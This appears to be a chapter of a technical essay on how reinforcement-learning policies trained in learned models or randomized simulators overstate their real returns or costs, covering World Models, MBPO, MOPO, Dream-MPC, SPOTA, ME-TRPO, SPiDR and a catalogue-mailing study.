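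*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases of unexpected behaviour by learning systems, lists the fireball policy among those that exploit a flawed environment rather than a flawed objective. Survival was the right goal, so a better-designed reward would not have helped.

### What temperature does

To make the learned game harder to exploit, Ha and Schmidhuber added randomness to it. The recurrent network's prediction is a mixture of five bell curves, which can represent different continuations, such as a monster firing or holding its fire. The learned game picks one of the curves at random according to their weights, then draws the next state from it. A setting called temperature, written τ, changes the odds. In the standard form, which Ha had used earlier in a program that draws sketches, a curve with weight w_k gets the new weight

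$$w_k(\tau) = \frac{w_k^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j w_j^{1/\tau}}$$

and the variance of each curve is multiplied by τ. At τ = 1 the learned game runs as the network learned it. Lower temperatures favour the likeliest continuation, and higher ones give unlikely continuations more of a chance.

Suppose there are only two continuations and the network gives a 5% chance that a monster fires. The chance falls to 0.3% at τ = 0.5 and to about one in six trillion at τ = 0.1. It rises to 7% at τ = 1.15 and to 9% at τ = 1.3. Fireballs also move less predictably at high temperatures, and the agent sometimes dies for no visible reason.

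Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents at five temperatures and tested them in 100 real games. The ± figures show how much scores varied between games. The last column is the learned-game score minus the real-game score.

| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 | +1893 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 | +1864 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 | +277 |
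| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 | −21 |
| Random moves | – | 210 ± 108 | – |
| Best earlier entry on the public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 | – |

The gap is largest at τ = 0.10, mainly because the monsters never fire, whatever the agent does, so almost any policy scores close to the maximum. The fireball trick has little to do with it. An error that raises all policies' scores equally gives training no basis for choosing among them, and the resulting agent did about as badly in the real game as random moves. The scores at τ = 0.50 are nearly the same, probably for a similar reason.

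The row for τ = 1.00 is closest to the robot company's situation, because the company's engineers train and score their policy in the model as fitted. The in-model estimate was too high by 277 steps, or about a third of the real score. A single pair of averages can't show how much of the overestimate came from selection and how much from errors that would have raised any policy's estimated score.

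At τ = 1.15 the gap reverses. The agent survived longer in the real game than in the harder learned game it had trained in. At τ = 1.30 the gap nearly vanishes. If each average comes from 100 games, the gap is more than three standard errors at τ = 1.00 (277), a little over two at τ = 1.15 (174), and less than one at τ = 1.30 (21).

The scores matched closely at τ = 1.30 because the learned game's added difficulty happened to offset its other errors, not because the game had become accurate. It was further from the network's own predictions than at any setting except the two lowest. As temperature rises, the gap goes from +277 to −174 and back to −21, so there is no obvious correction to apply at an untested setting.

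The errors also change which agents reach the pass mark of 750. At the two lowest temperatures, agents that fail badly in the real game pass in the learned one. At τ = 1.30, an agent that just passes in the real game fails in the learned one.

Choosing the temperature by the in-model score would have been even worse, because that score is highest at τ = 0.10, where the real score is lowest. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify 1.15 as the best setting because they had the real scores. The robot company could also add noise to its model, but it would need street trials to find out how much to add.

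The best agent's in-model score varies between tests. The appendix to *World Models* gives 959 over 1,024 games, the highest result in a series of tests during training. The table and the later version of the work, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), both give 918. Picking the highest result may have added a little selection bias, though chance could also explain the difference of 41.

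### Stopping the model after a few steps

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, limited how long a policy could run in the model. Their method, MBPO, starts each run, or rollout, from a state recorded in the real environment and ends it after a few steps. This gives the model's errors less time to build up and the policy less time to reach states where the model is wrong.

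They also measured how model error changes as a policy moves away from the data. They fitted a model to data from one policy, kept training the policy without refitting the model, and measured the model's error in the situations each later version encountered. The error rose as the policy diverged from the one that had collected the data. It rose more slowly when the model was fitted to more data, so more logged data makes the model more accurate near the logs as well as on them.

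The robot company would most like to have this measurement for its road-using policy, but it requires data on what happens under the new policy, which logs from the old policy don't contain. Janner and colleagues could safely collect such data for each new policy because their "real" environment was a physics simulator.

Their first theorem shows how little can be guaranteed without it. For a return J, it states

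$$J(\pi) \ge \hat J(\pi) - \left[\frac{2\gamma r_{\max}(\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{4 r_{\max}\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

Here Ĵ is the return in the model and r_max is the largest reward per step. The term ε_m is the model's error in situations that the old policy encounters, which engineers can estimate by testing the model on held-back trips, whereas the error term in the simulation lemma has to cover all situations. Limiting ε_m to the old policy's situations requires a second term, ε_π, which is the largest difference between the old and new policies' action probabilities. With γ = 0.99, rewards of at most 1, and both error terms at 1%, the bound allows the true return to be 598 below the in-model return, although no return can exceed 100.

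A second theorem covers short rollouts. Taken literally, it implies that the best length is zero, which means not using the model at all. Janner and colleagues traced this to the assumption that model error grows with policy change at the worst possible rate. When they replaced that rate with the rate they had measured, the best length could be above zero if the model was accurate enough.

In experiments with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training. Keeping them at 1 step retained much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for rollouts of 200 steps, but policies trained on them were worse. At 500 steps, the model was too inaccurate for effective learning.

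Janner and colleagues then ran a trained Hopper policy in both the model and the real environment. The two returns were highly correlated, and across all their tasks the model tended to underestimate the real return. They concluded that a policy may not exploit its model at all if the rollouts are short enough.

That is good evidence about MBPO, but MBPO keeps running the current policy in the real environment and refitting the model to the results, which a company with a fixed set of logs can't do. If MBPO's policy starts to rely on a mistaken prediction, the next batch of real data will show what actually happens. If the robot company's policy wrongly relies on cars stopping, the old logs contain few trips that could correct the error, and shortening the rollouts will not add any.

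Short rollouts also don't produce the number that the company has to report. A 15-step rollout from a logged state shows how the new policy does over 15 steps after the old policy has brought the robot to that state. No rollout starts from a state that only the new policy reaches. To estimate near-collisions over whole trips, the engineers must either run the model for whole trips, which brings back the accumulated errors, or add a learned estimate of the near-collisions after the first 15 steps, which has its own errors.

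### Charging the policy for uncertainty

MOReL, the pessimistic method that traps uncertain trips, was designed for fixed logs. So was MOPO, from the same year, which instead subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward at every step:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Here u measures the model's uncertainty about what follows action a in state s, and λ sets the size of the penalty. For the robot company, the corresponding change is to add λu to the predicted cost.

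Under one condition, this makes the in-model estimate safe to report. Let V(s) be the true expected cost from state s onwards under the new policy. If the model predicts the cost of each step correctly and its only errors are in what happens next, the true cost exceeds the in-model cost by

$$C(\pi) - \hat C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} g(s_t,a_t)\right], \qquad g(s,a) = \gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[V(s')]\right)$$

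where s′ is the next state. The sum runs over trips generated by the model, and g is the amount by which the model understates future cost at a single step. If λu is at least as large as g wherever the policy goes in the model, the penalized cost can't be lower than the true cost. This is true of every policy that meets the condition, including one that training picked for its low score, so selection cannot undo the guarantee. Neither added noise nor short rollouts offer anything comparable.

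The engineers can't calculate g because it depends on the real dynamics, which they don't know, so in practice they usually measure uncertainty by how much the members of an ensemble disagree. If every member has learned from the same few lucky trips that cars stop for robots, they will agree about the road, and the penalty will be close to zero where it should be largest.

Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, use a recent version of such a penalty and report how well it tracks the error. Dream-MPC chooses actions by planning. At each step it takes a few candidate action sequences from a trained policy, adjusts them to score better in a world model, and carries out the first action of the best one. It then observes the result and plans again. Counting from the current step, the score of a sequence is

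$$J = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\left(\gamma^h R(z_h,a_h) - \lambda u_h\right) + \gamma^H Q(z_H,a_H) - \lambda u_H$$

where z is the model's internal state, R the predicted reward, H the number of steps it looks ahead, and Q a learned estimate of the return after that. Several networks estimate Q separately, and u is the mean of their estimates multiplied by the standard deviation. With a mean of 100, a standard deviation of 10 and the chosen λ of 0.01, the penalty is 10. If all the networks give 100 when the right answer is 60, the penalty is zero.

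On Dog Run, a task in which a simulated dog with 38 controls has to run, Spieler and Behnke compared the networks' disagreement with the actual error in their estimates. The rank correlation was 0.68 when the policy acted without planning and 0.46 when Dream-MPC planned. Disagreement is a useful warning sign, but with a correlation of 0.46, large errors can still get small penalties. Spieler and Behnke suggest that planning lowers the correlation because replanning corrects some of the errors. Planning may also avoid actions with high penalties, which would leave a larger share of errors that the penalty misses.

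Pessimism can also hurt performance. When Spieler and Behnke added the penalty to TD-MPC2, an existing planning system, without retraining it, average scores fell in all three groups of tasks. The worst drop, from 5,037 to 399, was on a task in which a humanoid robot reaches for a point in space. Engineers who tune λ for performance will tend to keep it small, which doesn't ensure that λu is large enough to cover the model's errors.

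### A small gap between predicted and actual return

Spieler and Behnke also checked directly for model exploitation on Acrobot Swingup, where the controller has to swing a two-part pendulum upright and small differences in the pendulum's motion grow quickly. Over three training runs with ten test episodes each, the predicted and actual returns differed little. The version they tested had no uncertainty penalty, so a penalty cannot explain the small difference.

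Their tentative explanation is the short horizon and the replanning. This version looks 15 steps ahead, so its prediction errors have at most 15 steps to accumulate. A plan based on a wrong prediction controls only one action before the system observes the real state and plans again. The Take Cover agent, by contrast, trained in games of up to 2,100 steps without any real observations.

The amount of search may also matter. Dream-MPC compares five candidate sequences and evaluates the model 75 times per decision, while PlaNet, an older planner in the same experiments, evaluates it 120,000 times. Selection bias grows with the number of candidates, so a planner that tries only a few sequences close to its policy's own actions has fewer chances to find one whose value the model overestimates.

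Replanning helps less than this result suggests when a company wants a cost estimate before any street trial. Replanning corrects errors because each new plan starts from a real observation. If the engineers rehearse the whole delivery inside the learned model, each new plan starts from one of the model's predictions instead. The model's mistakes then carry over into the next plan, and the predicted cost includes none of the corrections that real observations would have allowed.

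Acrobot Swingup is also a lenient test of the estimate. In the main comparison, this version of Dream-MPC averaged 147 out of 1,000 points on the task. When a policy mostly fails, a model can predict its return by predicting little reward most of the time. Spieler and Behnke caution that their models may be less accurate in other environments.

On Dog Run, TD-MPC2's estimates of future return were too high early in training and too low by the end. Another test used value networks from a version of TD-MPC2 trained without planning to score a much stronger policy from a related system, BMPC. The networks gave almost the same low value to every episode, apparently because they had never been trained on the actions that earn high returns. A fixed safety margin would not have corrected both the overestimates and the underestimates, because it shifts every estimate in the same direction.

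## Robot controllers tested in simulators they were not trained in

Since a fixed safety margin won't work, engineers need to measure the error for the policy they have. One option is to run the finished policy in simulators that were not used to train it. Muratore and colleagues, who devised the catapult example, built the training algorithm SPOTA (Simulation-based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment) around this check and tried the resulting policies on two real machines.

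### Hand-built simulators with uncertain parameters

Engineers write the equations of motion in SPOTA's simulators by hand rather than learning them from data, and only the numbers that go into the equations are uncertain. One machine, the ball-balancer, is a plate that two motors tilt until a ball comes to rest at its centre. Its simulator has 21 uncertain numbers, including the ball's mass (5 grams on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6), the friction between ball and plate, and the delay before the motors respond, which can be up to 60 milliseconds. Each random draw of all 21 numbers gives one simulator. The other machine, the cart-pole, is a cart that moves along a rail to keep a pole upright.

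In domain randomization, roboticists train a policy on many simulators drawn at random from a distribution. The policy's score is its average return over the simulators drawn, and its true value is its average return over the whole distribution. Higher returns are better, so a score is overoptimistic when it exceeds the true value.

### The catapult after 30 visits

A policy's score in its own training simulators exceeds its true value, on average, by the simulation optimization bias plus the optimality gap. The full version of the catapult example quantifies both. Each planet has its own gravity and spring, and Venus comes up 70% of the time. The best spring setting gives an average height of 30.14 metres. After 30 visits, the person picks the setting that would have been best on those visits. Muratore and colleagues give a simulation optimization bias of about 0.91 metres, so the predicted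 height averages 29.23 metres.

The paper describes the 0.91 metres as the extra height of the real shot, but by its own definition the figure is the amount by which the prediction falls below the best achievable height. The extra height of the real shot is the optimality gap, which is about 0.92 metres when calculated from the paper's parameters. The two figures are nearly equal because height is a quadratic function of the spring setting, and other problems lack this symmetry. The person expects to reach 29.23 metres but reaches 31.05 on average, so the prediction is about 1.8 metres too low, twice the bias alone.

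### Estimating the gap with fresh simulators

Nobody can compute either gap for a real policy, because both depend on the best possible policy. SPOTA estimates the optimality gap instead. Write θ_c for the policy under test, called the candidate, and Ĵ_n for the average return over n simulators. The estimated gap is the best score that any policy can get in those simulators minus the candidate's score in them:

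$$\hat G_n(\theta_c) = \max_\theta \hat J_n(\theta) - \hat J_n(\theta_c), \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\hat G_n(\theta_c)\right] = G(\theta_c) + b_n$$

Here G is the true optimality gap and b_n is the simulation optimization bias for n simulators. The candidate's score is right on average because the candidate was not trained in these simulators. The best score is too high by b_n on average because it belongs to a policy chosen using the same simulators. The estimate therefore tends to overstate the candidate's optimality gap, which makes it conservative.

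The second equation fails if the candidate was trained in the same n simulators. A perfectly optimized candidate would then have the best score by construction, and its estimated gap would be zero however badly it performed elsewhere.

In the catapult example, Muratore and colleagues imitate an imperfect optimizer by adding a random error with a standard deviation of 15 centimetres to the spring setting. That error alone adds about 3.6 metres to the average height. At 30 visits, they report a true gap of 4.23 metres and an estimated gap of 4.97 metres. The difference of 0.74 metres roughly matches the bias of 0.91 metres, and chance variation between repetitions could explain the discrepancy.

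### How SPOTA decides when to stop

In its first round, SPOTA draws five simulators and trains a candidate policy in them. It then trains 20 reference policies, each in its own newly drawn simulator. Each reference policy starts from the candidate's weights, so training only has to improve on the candidate.

SPOTA next runs the candidate in each reference's simulator and subtracts the candidate's return from the reference's. Both policies start from the same positions with the same sensor noise, so neither is luckier in those respects. The reference has an advantage because it trained in that simulator. If it still does worse than the candidate, its training probably got stuck, and SPOTA substitutes another reference that did better in that simulator. If no reference beats the candidate, SPOTA records a difference of zero.

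The average of these differences is the estimated gap. To allow for chance, SPOTA uses the bootstrap: it resamples the differences 1,000 times with replacement and averages each resample. The upper bound is

$$\bar G^{U} = 2\bar G - Q_{0.05}$$

where Ḡ is the average of the original differences and Q₀.₀₅ is the value that 5% of the resampled averages fall below. Suppose the average difference is 40 and Q₀.₀₅ is 34. The bound is then 46. For the ball-balancer, the algorithm stops once the bound is 50 or less, a few percent of a perfect score. Otherwise it discards the candidate and trains a new one on ten simulators, with two for each reference, then on fifteen and three, and so on. The final bounds were 46.42 for the ball-balancer and 55.14 for the cart-pole, where the threshold was 60.

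The error that matters to the robot company is how much the candidate's score in its own training simulators overstates its performance. This error is the optimality gap plus the bias for that number of simulators. Each reference trains on a fifth as many simulators, and the bias is at least as large with fewer. If training always finds the best policy, the estimated gap is therefore also at least as large as this error, on average.

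A company with a cost limit needs to know whether the candidate's cost is under the limit, not how much better another policy might do. It could therefore skip the references and average the candidate's cost over fresh simulators. That average is right for the distribution as a whole. Skipping the references would also save most of the computation, since they use four fifths of all the simulated experience with the published settings.

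The stopping rule has two weaknesses. If the optimizer makes no progress on the references, they remain copies of the candidate, so the estimated gap is zero and the candidate passes. Muratore and colleagues call this dependence on the optimizer the method's most notable limitation. Repeating the test until a candidate passes also makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by chance. If a bad candidate had a 5% chance of passing in each round, the chance that one would pass within ten rounds would be about 40%. The upward bias of the estimated gap makes such passes less likely, and the larger sets in later rounds make the estimate more precise, but the algorithm does not adjust for the number of attempts.

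### On the real machines

Muratore and colleagues ran each policy 40 times on the real ball-balancer, five times from each of eight starting positions, for four seconds a run. They ran each policy 10 times on the cart-pole, for eight seconds a run, after another controller had swung the pole up. They did not train the policies further on either machine.

SPOTA's policies solved the tasks in most cases, as did those from EPOpt, an earlier method that also trains on randomized simulators but concentrates on the worst runs. The comparison policies came from PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, run in a single simulator set to the manufacturer's values. They solved the tasks in simulation but failed in all but two runs on the ball-balancer and in every run on the cart-pole.

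This is strong evidence against trusting a policy's score in the one simulator that trained it, but it doesn't separate the effect of selection from that of plain error in the simulator. Muratore and colleagues suspect that the ball-balancer's friction value was wrong, in which case a policy trained with a better value might have transferred. They suggest testing this by training on a range of friction values, but point out that doing the same for each parameter could soon take too long.

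The trials also provide more evidence about randomized training than about SPOTA's check, because EPOpt's policies transferred too, without such a check. Testing the bound itself would require knowing the best return any policy could achieve on the real machine, which is unknown.

All the policies had more trouble transferring from simulation to reality on the cart-pole. Muratore and colleagues attribute this to effects the simulator doesn't model, such as heavy wear on the plastic gear that drives the cart. Drawing new parameters doesn't add these effects, because the simulator's equations don't include them.

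### From physical parameters to network weights

The argument also applies to the robot company, whose models are learned rather than hand-written equations. It holds whether a model consists of 21 physical quantities or a million network weights, because it requires only that training picks a policy for its average score over some models, and that the policy's true value is its average score over all the models the same process could produce.

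However, the models are produced differently. The members of an ensemble usually differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. The company can train as many fresh members as it likes, and the policy's cost in a fresh member will, on average, equal its mean cost over the distribution of such members. But all of these networks are trained on the same logs, so a fresh member will share any error that the logs caused in all the others.

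Suppose again that ten policies all cause 10 near-collisions per thousand trips, with a limit of 8. Each member's error has a variance of 4, of which 3 comes from the logs and is shared by all members, and 1 comes from the member's own random start. The company averages the costs from four members and picks the policy with the lowest average. That average will typically be 7.23, and a fifth member not used in the choice will give 7.44 for the same policy. As the company uses more members for the choice, both figures approach 7.33, which is still well below the true rate of 10.

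SPOTA draws each set of physical parameters independently, so testing a policy on new sets reveals more. It exposes every source of overestimation except errors in the simulator's equations and in the ranges chosen for the parameters.

### ME-TRPO's 70% rule

Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues used an ensemble of networks, all fitted to the same data, to decide when to stop training a policy (*Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, 2018). In their method, ME-TRPO, a randomly chosen network predicts each step of a simulated trajectory during training, which makes it harder for the policy to rely on the quirks of any one network.

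They first showed that, with a single model of a simulated swimming robot, the predicted return rose during each round of policy training while the real return fell. Testing the policy from new starting states did not solve the problem, because the same model still scored the policy and, they wrote, "tends to make consistent mistakes".

After every five policy updates, ME-TRPO scores the policy in each learned model in its ensemble and compares each score with the earlier policy's. Training continues while the policy improves in more than 70% of the models. If that share stays at or below 70% for 25 updates, ME-TRPO stops training, uses the policy to collect new data in the real environment, and refits all the models. In the paper's tests, performance improved as the ensemble grew from 1 model to 5, 10 and 20.

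Adding members can make a worthless change to the policy less likely to pass. Suppose each member independently has an even chance of rating such a change as an improvement. With five members, at least four have to do so for the change to pass, which happens 19% of the time. With 20 members, at least 15 have to, which happens 2% of the time. But if the members share all their errors, they all rate the change the same way, and it passes half the time however many there are.

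The benefit also depends on how training uses the members. In *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Pacchiano, Ball and colleagues, 2020), the system chose the member with the most favourable prediction at each step, to encourage exploration. This rule selects for the members' errors, which a random choice would average, and it tended to pick the least accurate members. Larger ensembles did worse under this rule. On a simple balancing task, the average number of real steps needed rose from 2,000 with three members to 5,850 with ten. Excluding members whose predictions lay far from the average reduced the ten-member figure to 3,300.

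### When a held-out model stops being held out

ME-TRPO trains the policy in every member and applies the 70% rule to the same members, so none is held out. The company could reserve one member for checking, but its cost estimates would no longer be an independent check once the engineers used them to choose a policy. If the engineers trained in the other members, scored ten successive versions of the policy in the reserved one, and kept the version with the lowest estimated cost, that estimate would tend to be too low because it was selected as the lowest of ten.

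The engineers can safely look at the reserved member's scores, but once they use one to stop training, adjust a setting or reject a version, they need another model for the final figure. SPOTA avoids this problem by drawing new simulators every round. The company can also train a new member after choosing a policy, but that member will still have learned from the old logs.

*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) recommends keeping some tasks hidden until the final evaluation. As a more direct test, it suggests searching for policies with the highest predicted value in the model, running a safe subset of them in reality or in a trusted simulator, and reporting the difference between the predicted and measured values. This measures the model's error on the kind of policy that training tends to produce, though evaluators would have to decide which policies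 were safe enough to run.

Training can also draw new simulators at every step instead of reusing a fixed set. Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026) compared the two approaches in *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis*, using a standard control problem with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Drawing new systems at every step gave better controllers, with less variation between them. A policy that is never trained on the same simulator twice has little chance to fit the peculiarities of any one. Where new simulators are easy to generate, this removes much of the bias that SPOTA was built to detect.

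ME-TRPO's rule had a different purpose from the company's check. Kurutach and colleagues wanted a policy that learned quickly, and they found that stopping by the real return was not the best rule because it was too cautious to let the policy explore enough. Like MBPO, ME-TRPO also keeps collecting real data, so occasional exploitation of the model does little harm. The rule depends only on whether a policy has improved, so it can work well even when every model in the ensemble understates the policy's cost.

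### What the members agree on

If the members of an ensemble make similar predictions, a held-out member's predictions will probably be similar too. The spread among the members therefore indicates how much one could learn by testing on a held-out member, and researchers have compared that spread with the actual error.

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested a published ensemble of five predictors for a four-legged robot. If the spread of the five predictions matched their error, the true value would lie within one standard deviation of the ensemble's prediction about 68% of the time. For predictions up to 100 steps ahead, the true value was in that range 4.6% of the time. A sixth predictor trained in the same way would probably have given predictions close to the other five and far from the true value.

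Part of the cause is specific to that system. All five predictors share most of one network, and at each step they continue from the ensemble's average prediction, which stops them from drifting apart. When Singh let each predictor continue from its own predictions, the share rose to 33%. ME-TRPO's members are separate networks and may disagree more. The test covered only one robot with one gait, and Singh trained no policy, so none of the error came from selection.

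The spread was much better at ranking errors. Its rank correlation with the error was 0.90 over 100 steps, so the company could use disagreement to find the situations where its models are least reliable. This may fail for a policy that behaves differently from the logs. In a family of five world models, *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.678 in situations typical of the task policy, but only 0.027 in situations reached by random behaviour, a result it calls inconclusive. The company's new policy isn't random, but it goes into the road more often than the old one did.

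### When reality is not a typical draw

SPOTA's guarantee assumes that the distribution of simulators covers the real machine. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can ensure this and that they know of no way to assess transfer to a system from an unknown distribution.

Even when the assumption holds, the bootstrap bounds the average loss across simulators, not the loss in each one. This is weaker than the stated guarantee that, with about 95% probability, the policy loses no more than the threshold in a new simulator from the same distribution. For example, a policy that loses nothing in nine simulators out of ten and 400 in the tenth has an average loss of 40, so with enough draws it would pass the ball-balancer's threshold of 50.

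The same problem affects a safety limit. Suppose half the company's simulators have dry pavements, where a policy causes 4 near-collisions per thousand trips, and half have wet ones, where it causes 12. The average is 8, which meets the limit. Testing in new simulators with the same mix would give the same average, but if the company operates in a rainy city, the real figure is 12. Reporting results from the worst simulators alongside the average would reveal this.

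As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, address this case with a bound on the real cost:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \le \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[C_{\xi}(\pi)\right] + \frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[\bar D_{\xi}(\pi)\right]$$

Here ξ is a randomly drawn simulator, and D̄ is the average distance between its predicted next state and the real one, over the states the policy reaches in that simulator. L_C bounds how sharply the future cost can change between nearby states. The first term is the average cost that ordinary domain randomization keeps under the limit. The second is how much that average may underestimate the real cost.

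Engineers can't calculate how far a simulator is from reality, so SPiDR runs several random simulators from the same state and action and measures the variance of their predictions. During training, it multiplies this variance by a constant and adds the result to the cost of each step. On two real robots, policies trained this way stayed within their limits without any practice on the hardware. In the same experiments, ordinary domain randomization tended to underestimate the real cost. As with MOPO's penalty, the guarantee holds only if the penalty is at least as large as the error it stands for. The variance also can't account for something that every simulator leaves out, such as ice.

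Wrong parameter ranges can hide a risk and also train the policy to take it. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) describes two such failures in walking robots. When the simulated payloads were too heavy, the policy held the body too high and the robot tipped over. When the simulated ground had too much friction, the policy relied on grip that did not exist, and the robot slipped and fell. The return in simulation did not reveal these failures because the policies walked well there. They would have scored just as well in new simulators drawn from the same wrong ranges.

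Engineers can widen the training ranges, but *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that a policy trained across very different conditions may become too cautious or imprecise even under normal ones. It recommends measuring the important parameters as well as practical, randomizing what remains uncertain, and testing the policy at parameter settings held out from training. The company could put some of those settings outside the training range to see how quickly the policy's performance falls when the range is wrong.

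Real data can help to set the ranges. *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (Muratore, Eilers and colleagues, 2020) adjusts the distribution of simulators according to how well the resulting policies do on the real robot. This makes the ranges less likely to fail to cover the real robot, but it requires the real trials that the company wants to avoid. Those trials also become part of the selection, because the procedure stops once a policy's measured return passes a success threshold. That return will therefore tend to be slightly too high, and an unbiased figure requires new runs.

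*Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) instead fits the distribution to data recorded from the real system before training. The company could do this with its 50,000 logged trips and hold back as many simulators as it wanted, but all of them would still depend on the same trips, including the 100 on which the old policy happened to leave the kerb.

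## A mail-order firm's customer data, split between choosing and checking

When engineers fit every model to the same trips, all the models share the chance errors in those trips. To remove those errors, the engineers have to check the policy with records that weren't used to choose it. Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007) tried this in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, using a mail-order company's customer records. They had enough records to fit hundreds of separate models and see how much the estimates varied. The company wanted profit, so an overoptimistic estimate here is too high.

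### 1.72 million customers in 64 states

The company sold women's clothing by catalogue. It mailed catalogues 133 times between 1996 and 2002, each time deciding which customers would get one. A catalogue cost about 65 cents to mail. Whether it led to an order depended partly on what the company had mailed before, so each decision also affected later ones.

Mannor and colleagues described each customer with three standard industry measures: time since the last purchase, number of items bought, and average price of those items. They divided each measure into four levels, which gives 4³ = 64 states. In each state, the policy either mails a catalogue or doesn't. An observation covers one customer over one mailing period and records the state, action, profit and next state. The database held 164 million observations of 1.72 million customers, or about 95 per customer.

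The model is a table of averages. If customers in some state got a catalogue 10,000 times and then moved to a particular other state 300 times, the model gives that move a probability of 3%. Write P̂ for the estimated transition probabilities under a given policy and R̂ for the average profit it earns in each state. The predicted value of the policy is then

$$\hat Y = (I-\gamma \hat P)^{-1}\hat R$$

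where I is the identity matrix and the discount factor γ is 0.98 per mailing period. Ŷ lists one value for each starting state. The formula adds up the expected profit over all future periods exactly, so nobody has to simulate individual customers.

Mannor and colleagues first divided the data at random into 250 subsamples of about 657,000 observations each. They fitted a model to each subsample and used it to value the company's existing policy, without any optimization. The model fitted to all the data gave that policy an average value of $28.54 across the 64 states, which they treated as the true value. The 250 estimates averaged $28.65, with a standard deviation of $0.97 and a 95% range of $26.59 to $30.49.

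A company with only one such subsample could easily misjudge its own policy by a dollar, even with about 10,000 observations per state.

The $28.54 is itself a prediction from a 64-state model, not a figure from the company's accounts. If 64 states are too few to describe the customers, that error affects the full model and the subsamples alike. The study therefore measures only the errors that come from having limited data.

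### Why a fixed policy's estimate can be biased

Suppose an active customer earns the company $1 per period and stays active with probability p, and a customer who leaves never returns. The customer's value is 1/(1 − γp). With p = 0.9 and γ = 0.98, that comes to $8.47.

Suppose the company's estimate of p is equally likely to be 0.85 or 0.95. The estimate is right on average, but the predicted values are $5.99 and $14.49. Their average, $10.24, is 21% too high, even though the company has not chosen anything. Overestimating p raises the value by more than an equal underestimate lowers it, because each extra period of custom makes further periods possible.

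More data shrinks this bias quickly. If the estimate of p is either 0.89 or 0.91, the predicted values average $8.53, which is less than 1% too high. Errors a fifth as large have cut the bias to about a thirtieth, while the spread of the predictions has fallen only to about a sixth. Mannor and colleagues derived an approximation for the general case:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat Y] \approx Y + \gamma^2 XQY + \gamma XB, \qquad X = (I-\gamma P)^{-1}$$

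Q depends on the variances and covariances of the estimated transition probabilities. B comes from the correlation between errors in the profits and errors in the transitions. Errors in the profits alone cause no bias, because the value is linear in them.

Q and B shrink in proportion to 1/N, whereas the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. N is the number of observations of the rarest combination of state and action that the policy uses. For the robot company's road-using policy, N depends only on the 100 of the 50,000 trips on which a robot left the kerb.

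The bias in a cost estimate can go in either direction. If a stalled robot adds one unit of cost per step until it gets free, the estimate is too high on average, as in the customer example. If the robot adds no cost until it stalls permanently, the curve bends the other way and the estimate is too low on average.

In the catalogue data, the fixed-policy bias was small compared with the spread, and the difference between $28.65 and $28.54 was not statistically significant. The approximation for the spread worked well, with the full-sample value falling within two predicted standard deviations of the estimate 95.5% of the time. That share fell to 92.2% with a discount factor of 0.996, which gives distant periods more weight.

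### What optimization adds

Mannor and colleagues then fitted a model to a random part of the data, which they called the calibration sample, and computed the best policy in that model. They estimated this policy's value twice, first in the same model and then in a second model fitted to the remaining data, the validation sample.

With 1% of the data in the calibration sample, or about 1.6 million observations, the first value exceeded the second by an average of about $2.12, or 6.3% of the estimated best achievable value of $33.59. For the existing policy, samples of the same size gave an average bias of about 12 cents.

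They repeated the experiment with larger calibration samples and several discount factors. The table compares the results with those for the existing policy. The first two columns of results come from samples of 1% of the data and the last two from samples of 20%.

| Discount factor | Existing policy: bias | Existing policy: standard deviation | Optimized policy: excess of the calibration estimate | Optimized policy: shortfall from the best policy |
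|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.12% | 3.57% | 1.19% | 0.64% |
| 0.900 | 0.14% | 3.37% | 1.66% | 0.84% |
| 0.980 | 0.42% | 3.33% | 1.59% | 0.87% |
| 0.991 | 0.99% | 3.88% | 1.14% | 0.69% |
| 0.996 | 2.38% | 5.26% | 0.42% | 0.38% |

The article gives the size of the larger samples as both 20% of the data and roughly eight million observations, which would be only 5%. The 20% figure seems more likely to be right, because an excess of 6.3% at 1% of the data would fall to about 1.4% at 20% if it were inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

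With a discount factor of 0.98, the calibration estimate was 1.59% above the chosen policy's value, which was 0.87% below the best achievable value. The estimate was therefore 0.72% above the best achievable value. Muratore and colleagues call this 0.72% the simulation optimization bias and the 0.87% the optimality gap. Comparing the estimate only with the best achievable value would have missed more than half of the 1.59% error.

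The $33.59 figure is also biased slightly upward, because Mannor and colleagues chose the best policy and estimated its value using the same full data set. If the bias shrinks with the square root of the sample size, it would be about 0.6%, or 20 cents, which is much smaller than the gain of about $5 over the existing policy.

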